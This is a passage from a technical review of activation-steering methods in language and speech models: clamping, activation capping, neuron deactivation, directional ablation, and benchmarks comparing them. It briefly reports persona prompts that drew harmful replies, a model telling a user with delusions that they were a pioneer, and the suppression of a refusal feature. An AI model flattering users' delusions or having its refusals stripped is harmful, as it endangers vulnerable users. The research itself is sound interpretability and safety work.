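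The value chosen for the clamp mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Setting the refusal direction to zero made the model produce strings of digits and fragments, while setting it to its average without refusal produced fluent text. Both edits remove all variation along the direction, so the damage must have come from the choice of zero. This is strong evidence, but only about one model. Marshall and colleagues note that setting the direction to zero had a much milder effect in Llama 2.

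### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided clamp to keep chat models in their usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the mean activation across those roles from the mean when the model answered as itself. This gave a direction called the assistant axis. Readings along it stayed fairly high in conversations about coding and writing, but fell when users described emotional distress or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Models with lower readings also tended to give more harmful answers to the next request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude.

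Their edit, activation capping, is

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Activation capping raises the reading to the threshold τ when it is below τ. When the reading is above τ, the minimum is zero, so the edit leaves it unchanged. Despite its name, the method sets a floor, and replacing min with max would make it set a ceiling.

Lu and colleagues tested several ranges of layers and thresholds at four percentiles of the readings in 912,000 responses. Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings used the 25th percentile, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some settings raised them slightly.

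A 60% cut still leaves many harmful replies. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of scores, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. They then replayed several long conversations with those settings. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions about AI sentience that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

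Capability may have held up because a floor leaves readings above the threshold unchanged, including the differences between them. But the threshold was close to the average reading of a normal Assistant reply, so many ordinary tokens must also have been pushed up, perhaps by too little to affect benchmark scores.

A threshold also depends on the text used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared each language's average activation with the English thresholds at the same eight Qwen layers and found that the thresholds do not transfer. Capping steers even ordinary replies if a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, and if they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

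### A fixed push and a correction towards a target

Control engineers distinguish an input fixed in advance from feedback, which measures a system and corrects it towards a target. The simplest feedback is proportional: the correction is a constant K times the error, the distance to the target. For one direction at one token, this gives

h′ = h + K(c − v · h)v

Full clamping is K = 1. At K = 0.5, the edit closes half the gap to the target and keeps half the natural variation between tokens. Above K = 1, it overshoots the target.

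Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this theory across the layers of a model. Proportional control has a known weakness, the steady-state error, which appears when something keeps disturbing the system. A one-dimensional version of their equations shows why. Let e be the error at one layer, and suppose the layer passes it on unchanged apart from a disturbance w. After a correction of Ke, the error at the next layer is

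e_next = e − Ke + w

The error stops changing when Ke = w, so e = w/K. Even with full clamping (K = 1) at every layer, the error is therefore w at each new layer. Clamping at only one layer is worse, because the error then grows by w at every layer above it. This may be why capping a single layer was not enough for Lu and colleagues.

The remedy in control engineering is to add an integral term, which accumulates past errors and keeps pushing until none remains. It tends to overshoot, so a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error changes, damps it. With all three terms, the steering vector for layer k is

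u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k − 1)), with the sum over earlier layers j

Here r(k) is a vector, the difference between the mean activations on wanted and unwanted examples at layer k. The feedback operates only while the experimenter constructs the steering vectors. In the toxicity test, the model then added the finished vectors at run time, regardless of the current token's activations. The method therefore corrects an average error, whereas clamping corrects the error of each token. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues classify ordinary adding as proportional control, but it still adds the full vector to a token that is already at the target.

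Their test on toxic text measures two improvements separately. In the table, "one pass" means computing each layer's vector from the unsteered model, and "layer by layer" means computing it after applying the edits at earlier layers. MMLU is the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier.

| Steering vectors | Toxic texts, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic texts, Llama 3 8B | MMLU, Gemma | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
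| None | 4.17% | 5.80% | 53.1 | 65.3 |
| One pass | 1.12% | 1.78% | 51.7 | 64.4 |
| Layer by layer | 0.68% | 1.21% | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Layer by layer, three terms | 0.51% | 0.72% | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Taking earlier edits into account helped more than the extra terms did. The extra terms added 0.17 points in Gemma and 0.49 in Llama, which is about as large as the variation between runs. The results therefore support measuring again after each edit more than they support any particular controller, and clamping at several layers does this remeasuring automatically.

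### Lost variation and wrong readings

Two-sided clamping erases differences in a feature's value between tokens, and those differences can carry information. The highest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature came almost entirely from references to the bridge itself, while weaker ones also came from similar bridges and nearby attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a model may use the strength of an activation to express confidence that a concept is present. After clamping, later layers get the same feature value for a sentence about the bridge and a sentence about soup. Similarly, a code-error feature held at one value no longer helps to locate the error.

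The opposite problem arises at tokens where the feature would otherwise be inactive. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for functions that add numbers while the model read code with no addition in it, and the model responded as if someone had asked it to add. This is useful for testing what a feature does, but in a deployed model it would be a side effect on every text where the concept doesn't belong.

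Clamping, unlike adding, also depends on the encoder. Shi and colleagues describe a failure called absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one represents the same information. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short". A feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead, and deactivating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Clamping the S feature at 5 would add the full 5 at that token, on top of the contribution from the "short" feature. Clamping it at zero would change nothing, even though the concept was present. In first-letter tests, average absorption rates reached about 35% in some autoencoders, but that figure depends on thresholds the experimenters set by hand.

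Smaller errors in the encoder's reading also make a clamp miss its target. If the encoder reads a true level of 6 as 5, clamping at 8 adds 3 and the level ends up at 9. Clamping along a plain direction v can miss because other concepts interfere with the reading. If another concept is present at a level of 10 and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with v, it adds 3 to the reading, so a clamp at 5 leaves the intended concept at 2.

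These errors matter less when the target is higher. With a target of 10 times the maximum, missing the feature entirely changes the push by at most a tenth. The same mistake can determine whether the clamp turns the feature up or down when the target is half the maximum.

### Targets outside the normal range

Errors in reading a feature's value matter little when the target is extreme, but extreme targets push activations to values the model has not encountered. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values from −10 to 10 times a feature's maximum, and generally needed values outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they moved one feature at a time, so it had to stand in for the several related features that are active together in ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically broke down, for example by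 endlessly repeating the same token.

Performance can suffer before the text breaks down. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that feature steering substantially degraded performance even when it controlled the target behaviour. Clamping a feature within its normal range can still affect concepts other than the intended one. Shi and colleagues describe a study of clinical recordings in which the experimenters clamped features at their average values for a target group, such as normal recordings. Some concepts responded selectively, but age and disease were so entangled that neither could be suppressed alone.

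The clearest measurements of activations leaving the normal range come from image generators. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examines published methods that use negative multipliers to erase objects such as horses from images. Some multiply a feature's reading by a negative factor wherever it is above average. For example, a factor of −2 turns a reading of 3 into −6, a change of −9. Unlike a clamp at a fixed negative value, this makes the largest changes where the concept is strongest and leaves weak readings unchanged.

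Shi and colleagues report that, at the median multiplier, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal distribution, depending on the autoencoder. A model used to judge the images detected visible faults in 43 to 61% of them, compared with 1 to 2% for the unedited generators. Smaller multipliers left traces of the object. Cassano and colleagues then used the features only to find the parts of the image that contained the object, and replaced the activations there with others from the same image. For one method, this cut the fault rate from 57% to 16.3%. The features were therefore accurate enough to locate the object, and much of the damage came from the values written by the original edit.

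Two details limit what this implies for clamping in language models. First, some of the methods passed the autoencoder's output to the generator without adding back the reconstruction error, so negative values may not have caused all the faults. Second, negative steering can work well in text. Shi and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them once the prompts expressed harmful intent. Steering a single refusal feature negatively brought accuracy back to 93%. Anthropic's preliminary report included no broad test of side effects, so it is unknown what else the steering changed.

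## Deactivating neurons and removing directions

Deactivating a unit means clamping it at zero. This usually avoids the extreme values that make high clamps damaging, though zero is itself extreme for some units. Deactivation also changes nothing where a unit is already inactive, but many units are never fully inactive, so deactivating them changes their value on every input.

### From a list of neurons to an edited run

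An experimenter first has to choose neurons. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which uses neurons to pick training texts, scores each one by the size of u · x, the linear factor in the formula for gated neurons, and takes the highest scorers in every layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score neurons by their estimated effect on one particular output. To find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement, they compare an input such as "The parents" with "The parent" and compute

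(a(x) − a(x′)) × ∂m/∂a

Here a(x) and a(x′) are a neuron's activations on the two inputs, and m is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the inputs and affects the verb. A third approach is to choose neurons by what they do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search did this using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron's output vector contributes.

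The edit itself takes place inside the MLP block. Once the block has computed its neurons' activations, the edit sets the chosen ones to zero, and the block then writes to the residual stream without them. If h is the stream as it would have been after the block, the edited stream is

h′ = h − Σ aᵢwᵢ, summed over the deactivated neurons

Deactivating a neuron whose activation is 3 removes three times its output vector. At a token where its activation is 0.1, deactivating it changes almost nothing.

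This removes only what those neurons wrote. If an attention head or another neuron writes along the same direction, that contribution stays. Directional ablation removes everything along a unit direction u, whatever wrote it:

h′ = h − u(u · h)

If a vector has length 15 and a component of 9 along the unit direction u, subtracting that component shortens the vector to 12. After the next block's rescaling, everything else in the vector is 25% larger than it would have been without the subtraction. Later layers can write along u again, so experimenters often repeat the subtraction at every layer. They can also make the edit permanent by subtracting u(u · w) from every vector w that the model can write to the stream.

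In mean ablation, the push is μ − a, where a is the neuron's activation and μ is its average over a set of reference texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this deletes only the information that varies across the reference texts and preserves whatever is constant. For example, a neuron that signals English keeps its signal if all the reference texts are in English, but loses it if they are in many languages.

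### When the edit depends on the input

Deactivating a sparse feature changes the residual stream in that layer only at the few tokens where the feature is active, although attention can carry the effect to later tokens. A steering vector needs a separate gate to be this selective. Deactivation fails if the encoder misses the concept, because there is then no activation to remove.

Splitting the push into two parts shows where this breaks down:

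−a = −(a − μ) − μ

Setting a unit to zero is equivalent to mean ablation plus a constant shift, which adds −μ times the unit's output vector at every token, where μ is the unit's average activation. The shift has little effect if the unit is usually at zero, but it makes up most of the edit if the average is 5.

| Unit | Activation | Push, setting to zero | Push, setting to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
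| Sparse feature, average near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse feature, average near 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| Dense neuron, average 5 | 4 | −4 | +1 |
| Dense neuron, average 5 | 6 | −6 | −1 |
| Gated neuron, average 0 | −2 | +2 | +2 |

Deactivating the dense neuron therefore has the same side effects as adding, including changes to activations at tokens unrelated to the target. Directional ablation has the same problem when the activations' average component along the direction is far from zero. Marshall and colleagues found this in a recurrent network, which wrote strings of digits after the ablation.

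Gated neurons are rarely at exactly zero, because Swish returns a small negative number when the gate is nearly closed, and their negative activations can carry meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron then subtracts its output vector, which makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. An experimenter who looked only at its highest positive activations would switch it off without knowing what it did.

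### Several functions in one neuron

The same neuron promotes "John" when a model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Deactivating that neuron to make the model less helpful to password crackers could also weaken an answer about the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This makes it easier to interpret what a neuron is doing at a given token, but it helps less with deactivation. Deactivation normally lasts for a whole text or deployment, so it removes both functions even if they never occur together.

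### Zero as an abnormal value

Zeroing does the most damage when it is applied to activations that hardly vary. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 2 7B reach values of about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These values occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting four of them to zero at one layer sent perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four ordinary coordinates had no effect, and neither did setting the massive ones to their averages. The model therefore depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text.

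Later tests showed that models differ widely in this respect. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the edit on a broader range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of them.

| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
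| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break when activations were set to zero. Setting them to their mean was almost always harmless, so the damage in the models that did break came from using zero as the replacement value.

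*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the huge values arise. One or two early blocks write them into the stream, where they stay until late blocks cancel them. They dominate the length of the token's vector, so after rescaling, every block in between receives nearly the same input from that token, whatever the text. Attention heads can use this constant input to make the token a sink, which attracts attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the MLP output that creates the massive values at the first token also removed the sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the sink's share then goes to other tokens, and the head mixes in information it would otherwise have left out.

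A few units elsewhere can matter as much. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked units in 21 models by how much they reacted to noise in the input, then set them to zero one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took three units in Gemma 7B, seven in Llama 3.3 70B and 28 in one 32-billion-parameter model. The collapse was sudden, and testing neurons one at a time would not have predicted it. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first deactivation, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third.

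Most of these critical units were in the down projection, the matrix that holds the neurons' output vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries in the down projections of the blocks that create massive activations. Critical units and massive activations may therefore be related, although Qin and colleagues say they ruled out the possibility that their units are simply the ones with unusually large values.

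Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts a value that misleads them, either because it resembles a different input or because it conflicts with everything else in the stream. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

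a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the output is always a

Zero, the mean and a* all contain no information about the current text, so substituting any of them deletes the same amount of information. Any extra damage from zeroing compared with a* must therefore come from spoofing. On a task where GPT-2 Small has to name the right person in a sentence, a* did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean, for the median component. Nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore due to spoofing, which made the component look more important than it was.

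These components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks in a small model from 2019, and the share may be lower for single neurons, many of which are usually near zero. The newer *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. To steer a model, an experimenter could also adapt the method by choosing the constant that does the least damage on ordinary text while still removing the unwanted behaviour.

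### Compensation by later layers

Deactivation can also have less effect than expected because later layers can partly compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely next word, lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined single attention heads on general text and found that this self-repair was imperfect and noisy, and varied widely between heads.

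A newer explanation, argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), is that some units always work against others, even in the unedited model, and nothing gets repaired. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of an answer, and a later unit responds by subtracting 3. Deactivating the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by 7. An experimenter who expected a fall of 10 would attribute the difference of 3 to repair.

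They tested this on four models that had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activations of these neurons step by step from their normal value to the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They measured the position on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the value on the matching statement, and recorded how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on only after a loss would contribute nothing new at first and then jump. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

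E = b + γλ

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which makes them counterweights, and positive in the other 16, which passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

The same scale shows how zeroing a neuron whose activation is never zero can distort its signal instead of removing it. Suppose the activation is 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, removes the signal from both. Setting it to zero pushes both towards "false". It gives λ = −2 on a true statement, which is well past the normal value for a false one, and λ = 2 on a false statement, which doubles the signal that it is false.

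The relationship is a straight line only between the two natural values, and zero can lie outside that range. The evidence also comes mainly from one narrow task and from units that Ahmad and colleagues selected because they write truth-related words. Counterweights are therefore a well-supported cause of self-repair in that setting and a plausible one elsewhere.

### Concepts spread over many units

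Deactivating a single neuron often has little effect. In the experiments on choosing training texts, it changed the loss so little that noise could hide the effect, and the experimenters had to deactivate neurons in groups to measure it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

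Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's ability to match verbs to their subjects, counting a neuron once for each token position where it mattered. Setting every other neuron to its mean left the skill almost intact, while setting only these to their means almost eliminated it. That is a small number for a model with 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. But this is a simple skill, the test sentences followed four fixed templates, and the behaviours that people want to steer are usually less regular.

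When a behaviour is spread across many neurons, deactivating too few leaves it in place, perhaps partly because components that counteract it start to do so less. Deactivating more neurons removes more of the behaviour but also disables their other functions. Directional ablation does not require finding all the neurons, because it removes whatever they jointly write along u. However, it also removes the contributions of neurons that use the same direction for something else.

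### Twenty neurons per layer

The experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* shows how much the choice of neurons matters. The experimenters recorded the neurons with the largest u · x on 10,000 random inputs and deactivated the top 20 in each of the model's 28 layers, 560 in all. That is 0.33% of the MLP neurons, or 0.12% of the units in the paper's count, which includes units outside the MLP blocks. Smaller tests used 28 neurons. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag (common sense) and TriviaQA (trivia), and the average of six benchmarks.

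| Deactivated neurons | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 36.3% | 60.6% |
| 560 at random | 66.8% | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| 560 with the highest scores | 45.6% | 0.3% | 37.1% |
| 28 at random | 66.9% | 36.2% | 60.5% |
| 28 with the highest average score | 67.0% | 36.2% | 60.3% |
| 28 that best separate HellaSwag from random text | 52.9% | 2.0% | 42.8% |

Deactivating the selected 560 neurons lowered the model's score by 23.5 points on average, compared with only 0.2 points for a random 560. Deactivating just 28 well-chosen neurons caused most of that drop, lowering the score by 17.8 points.

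The 28 neurons with the highest average score were almost irrelevant, which is surprising if zeroing is most harmful for units with a large average. The scoring method may explain this, because it measures only the linear factor of a gated neuron. When the gate is nearly closed, the activation stays small even if that factor is large.

In the last row, deactivating neurons chosen because they responded differently to HellaSwag lowered the HellaSwag score by 14.0 points and the TriviaQA score by 34.3. Neurons that respond selectively to one kind of text evidently affect the model's performance on other kinds too, so deactivating them can have large side effects. TriviaQA is also the only one of the six benchmarks that requires the model to write out an exact answer instead of choosing among options, so a general disturbance of the model's writing would show up there first. The experimenters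 did not try mean ablation, which could have shown how much of the damage came from losing information and how much from setting activations to an abnormal value of zero.

### Are neurons the right units to switch off?

For several years, most interpretability researchers preferred features to neurons because superposition seemed to give neurons arbitrary mixtures of functions. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped find some of the original examples of mixed neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence. He splits each neuron into two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

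If Cammarata is right, deactivating a neuron should mostly affect subjects related to the target. One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Switching it off would then affect those related subjects, but not arbitrary ones. There could still be more side effects than his 90% estimate suggests. Deactivation removes both poles of a neuron, and each may have its own function. It also removes weak activations, and Cammarata says that the figure depends on how many of those one counts.

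*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, adds deactivation experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's MLP blocks consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which confirms that strongly negative activations matter too.

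This result supports the idea that deactivating a nearly inactive neuron does little harm. The selection changes from token to token, and a neuron that is weak at one token may be among the strongest at the next, so the result does not mean that 92% of the neurons are dispensable. Permanently switching off a third of one percent of the MLP neurons ruined the smaller Qwen model.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also defend neurons, but they looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Besides the 1% figure for unrelated concepts, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But they accept that recalling a fact involves many neurons, so their defence is more about whether one can interpret neurons than about whether switching one off will have a clean effect.

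*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published on 28 November, applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in all four families of ordinary, single-network models.

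| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 × |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 × |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 × |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 × |

Both sides can therefore claim that scale supports them, depending on whether they count the share or the number of contributing neurons. The number seems more relevant to deactivation. If hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to a single prediction, an experimenter who deactivates only a few is more likely to miss others that support the behaviour.

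The reply also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left one shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, although it needed only 12% when all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet run that check on Goodfire's model, and a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% is still to come.

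## Experiments that compare adding with clamping

A large benchmark favoured adding over clamping by almost two to one, an experiment with a single feature favoured clamping, and the result in speech models depended on the strength. The two methods performed about equally only with vectors trained for steering. The differences are unexpected because a sparse feature is inactive at nearly every token, so clamping it at a high value makes almost the same edit as adding its decoder vector at that strength.

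### Five hundred concepts in two Gemma models

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They steered at two layers in each model, towards 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from short labels that language models had written for the features of published sparse autoencoders.

For each concept, the steered model answered ten everyday instructions at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

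S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five supplied the reported score.

In one example, adding a feature for "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" made the model answer a biology question with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then praise the species for taking part. The judge gave the answer 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2.

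The main experiment added decoder vectors. An appendix repeats it with a two-sided clamp and with a floor, restoring the reconstruction error in both.

| Operation | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Two-sided clamp | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |
| Floor | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

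The four scores for the two-sided clamp actually average 0.093, so the published row contains a small error, but it doesn't affect the comparison with adding.

All these scores are low because both operations failed most of the time. An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero on one of the three qualities, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of answers avoided a zero. For the two-sided clamp, the limit is about 9%. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

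The floor scored about the same as the two-sided clamp, so clamping's poor result did not come from turning the concept down where it was already strong.

Wu and colleagues also report that when they clamped features at between 0.4 and 100 times their maximum reading, small values acted much like large ones. Both put more of the concept into the output and made the model follow the instruction less closely. This is odd because a clamp at 0.4 times the maximum should be a mild edit.

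Their formula suggests a possible cause. It computes the reading as the encoder's dot product with the activation, e · h, without the bias and cut-off that make most readings zero. If the code did the same, the push at each token was c − e · h, which depended mainly on e · h when the target c was small. The formula may only be shorthand, but an error of this kind could also explain why two operations that should be nearly identical scored so differently.

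### One Eiffel Tower feature in Llama

An experimenter who tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the opposite. The experimenter hand-picked one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32, with a maximum reading of 4.77. A different language model judged the answers on the same three qualities.

One experiment added the feature's vector at different strengths on 50 prompts. Weak additions had no visible effect. Once the added vector reached about half the usual length of an activation vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's maximum activation, the model began to mention the tower, and the relevance and fluency of its answers fell abruptly. Stronger additions produced strings such as "E E E E", which no longer mentioned the tower.

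The useful range was narrow and varied with the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but its business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but its answer about who it was became repetitive gibberish. Strengths above 20, about four times the maximum reading, almost always made the text incoherent, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet had stayed coherent at ten times the maximum.

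The experimenter then tested adding at its best strength on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Adding scored 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for relevance, 0.78 for fluency and 0.44 overall. An ordinary instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67 overall. Clamping the feature at the same strength raised the judge's concept score and produced more explicit mentions of "Eiffel" than adding did, without harming relevance or fluency.

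The experimenter offers two untested explanations. Clamping may prevent excessive readings when the text is already about the tower, or it may overcome features that suppress the concept in response to steering. Such features would resemble the counterweights found in deactivation experiments. A clamp at layer 15 could overcome only the ones that act at or before layer 15, because it cannot undo what later layers do.

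Reusing the strength tuned for adding makes the result harder to interpret. Clamping might have done even better at a strength tuned for it. It might also have done better than adding only because it made larger changes, depending on how the experiment took the reading. An encoder's reading is never negative, so clamping to 9 adds at most 9. The plain projection onto the decoder vector can be negative, and clamping a token with a projection of −3 would add 12. A separate sweep of strengths for clamping would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

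### Speech and the build-up of pushes

The strongest argument for clamping concerns models whose steered output becomes part of their next input. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) tested it on three text-to-speech systems in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*. These systems generate speech one token at a time from a text, a recording of the voice to imitate, and the speech produced so far.

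To find a direction for speaking rate, they took 500 recordings and made faster and slower copies with the same pitch. The direction v runs from the mean activation on slow speech to the mean on fast speech. They measured readings from the mean on normal speech, μ₀:

s(h) = v · (h − μ₀)

A strength of k = 1 corresponds to Δ, half the distance between the average readings of fast and slow speech. The two edits are then

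- adding: h′ = h + kΔv
- clamping: h′ = h + (kΔ − s(h))v

Suppose each new token starts with 80% of the previous token's reading, because the model tends to keep a steady rate. Adding −2 at every token gives readings of −2, then 0.8 × (−2) − 2 = −3.6, then −4.88, eventually approaching −10. Clamping at −2 changes the reading by −2 at the first token and by only −0.4 at each later one, so the reading stays at −2.

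Verdini and colleagues first compared the operations at k = −2, a strong slowdown. Qwen3-TTS read one 17-word sentence in 50 voices, and each of the other systems read it in 20. Speaker similarity measures how closely the output matches the voice it should imitate, and the last column gives the share of recordings that never ended on their own.

| System and edit | Words per second | Word errors | Speaker similarity | Never ended |
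|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, none | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-TTS, adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 0.10 | 92% |
| Qwen3-TTS, clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0.52 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS, none | 3.48 | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS, adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 0.53 | 25% |
| MOSS-TTS, clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0.79 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2, none | 3.44 | 7.3% | 0.81 | 0% |
| CosyVoice2, adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0.73 | 0% |
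| CosyVoice2, clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 0.81 | 0% |

Restoring each vector's original length after the edit did not change this picture, so the damage did not come from longer activation vectors.

The effect of adding built up over one very long test sentence, with Qwen3-TTS speeding up throughout at k = +2. With clamping, it reached a faster rate within a few words and held it. Adding at k = −2 failed within the first few words, and the model never spoke the rest.

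However, the same k has different effects in adding and clamping. Slowing MOSS-TTS by about a quarter took a k of −0.66 with adding and −1.47 with clamping. The stress test at −2 was therefore three times the practical strength for adding but only 1.4 times for clamping. Some of clamping's advantage comes from this difference in scale.

Verdini and colleagues also compared the operations at the same effect sizes, a 25% speed-up and a 25% slowdown. They calibrated k separately for each system and operation, then used those values on a public test set of 1,088 recordings in 666 voices, with each recording paired with a new text to speak. The table gives word errors.

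| System | No edit | Slower, adding | Slower, clamping | Faster, adding | Faster, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
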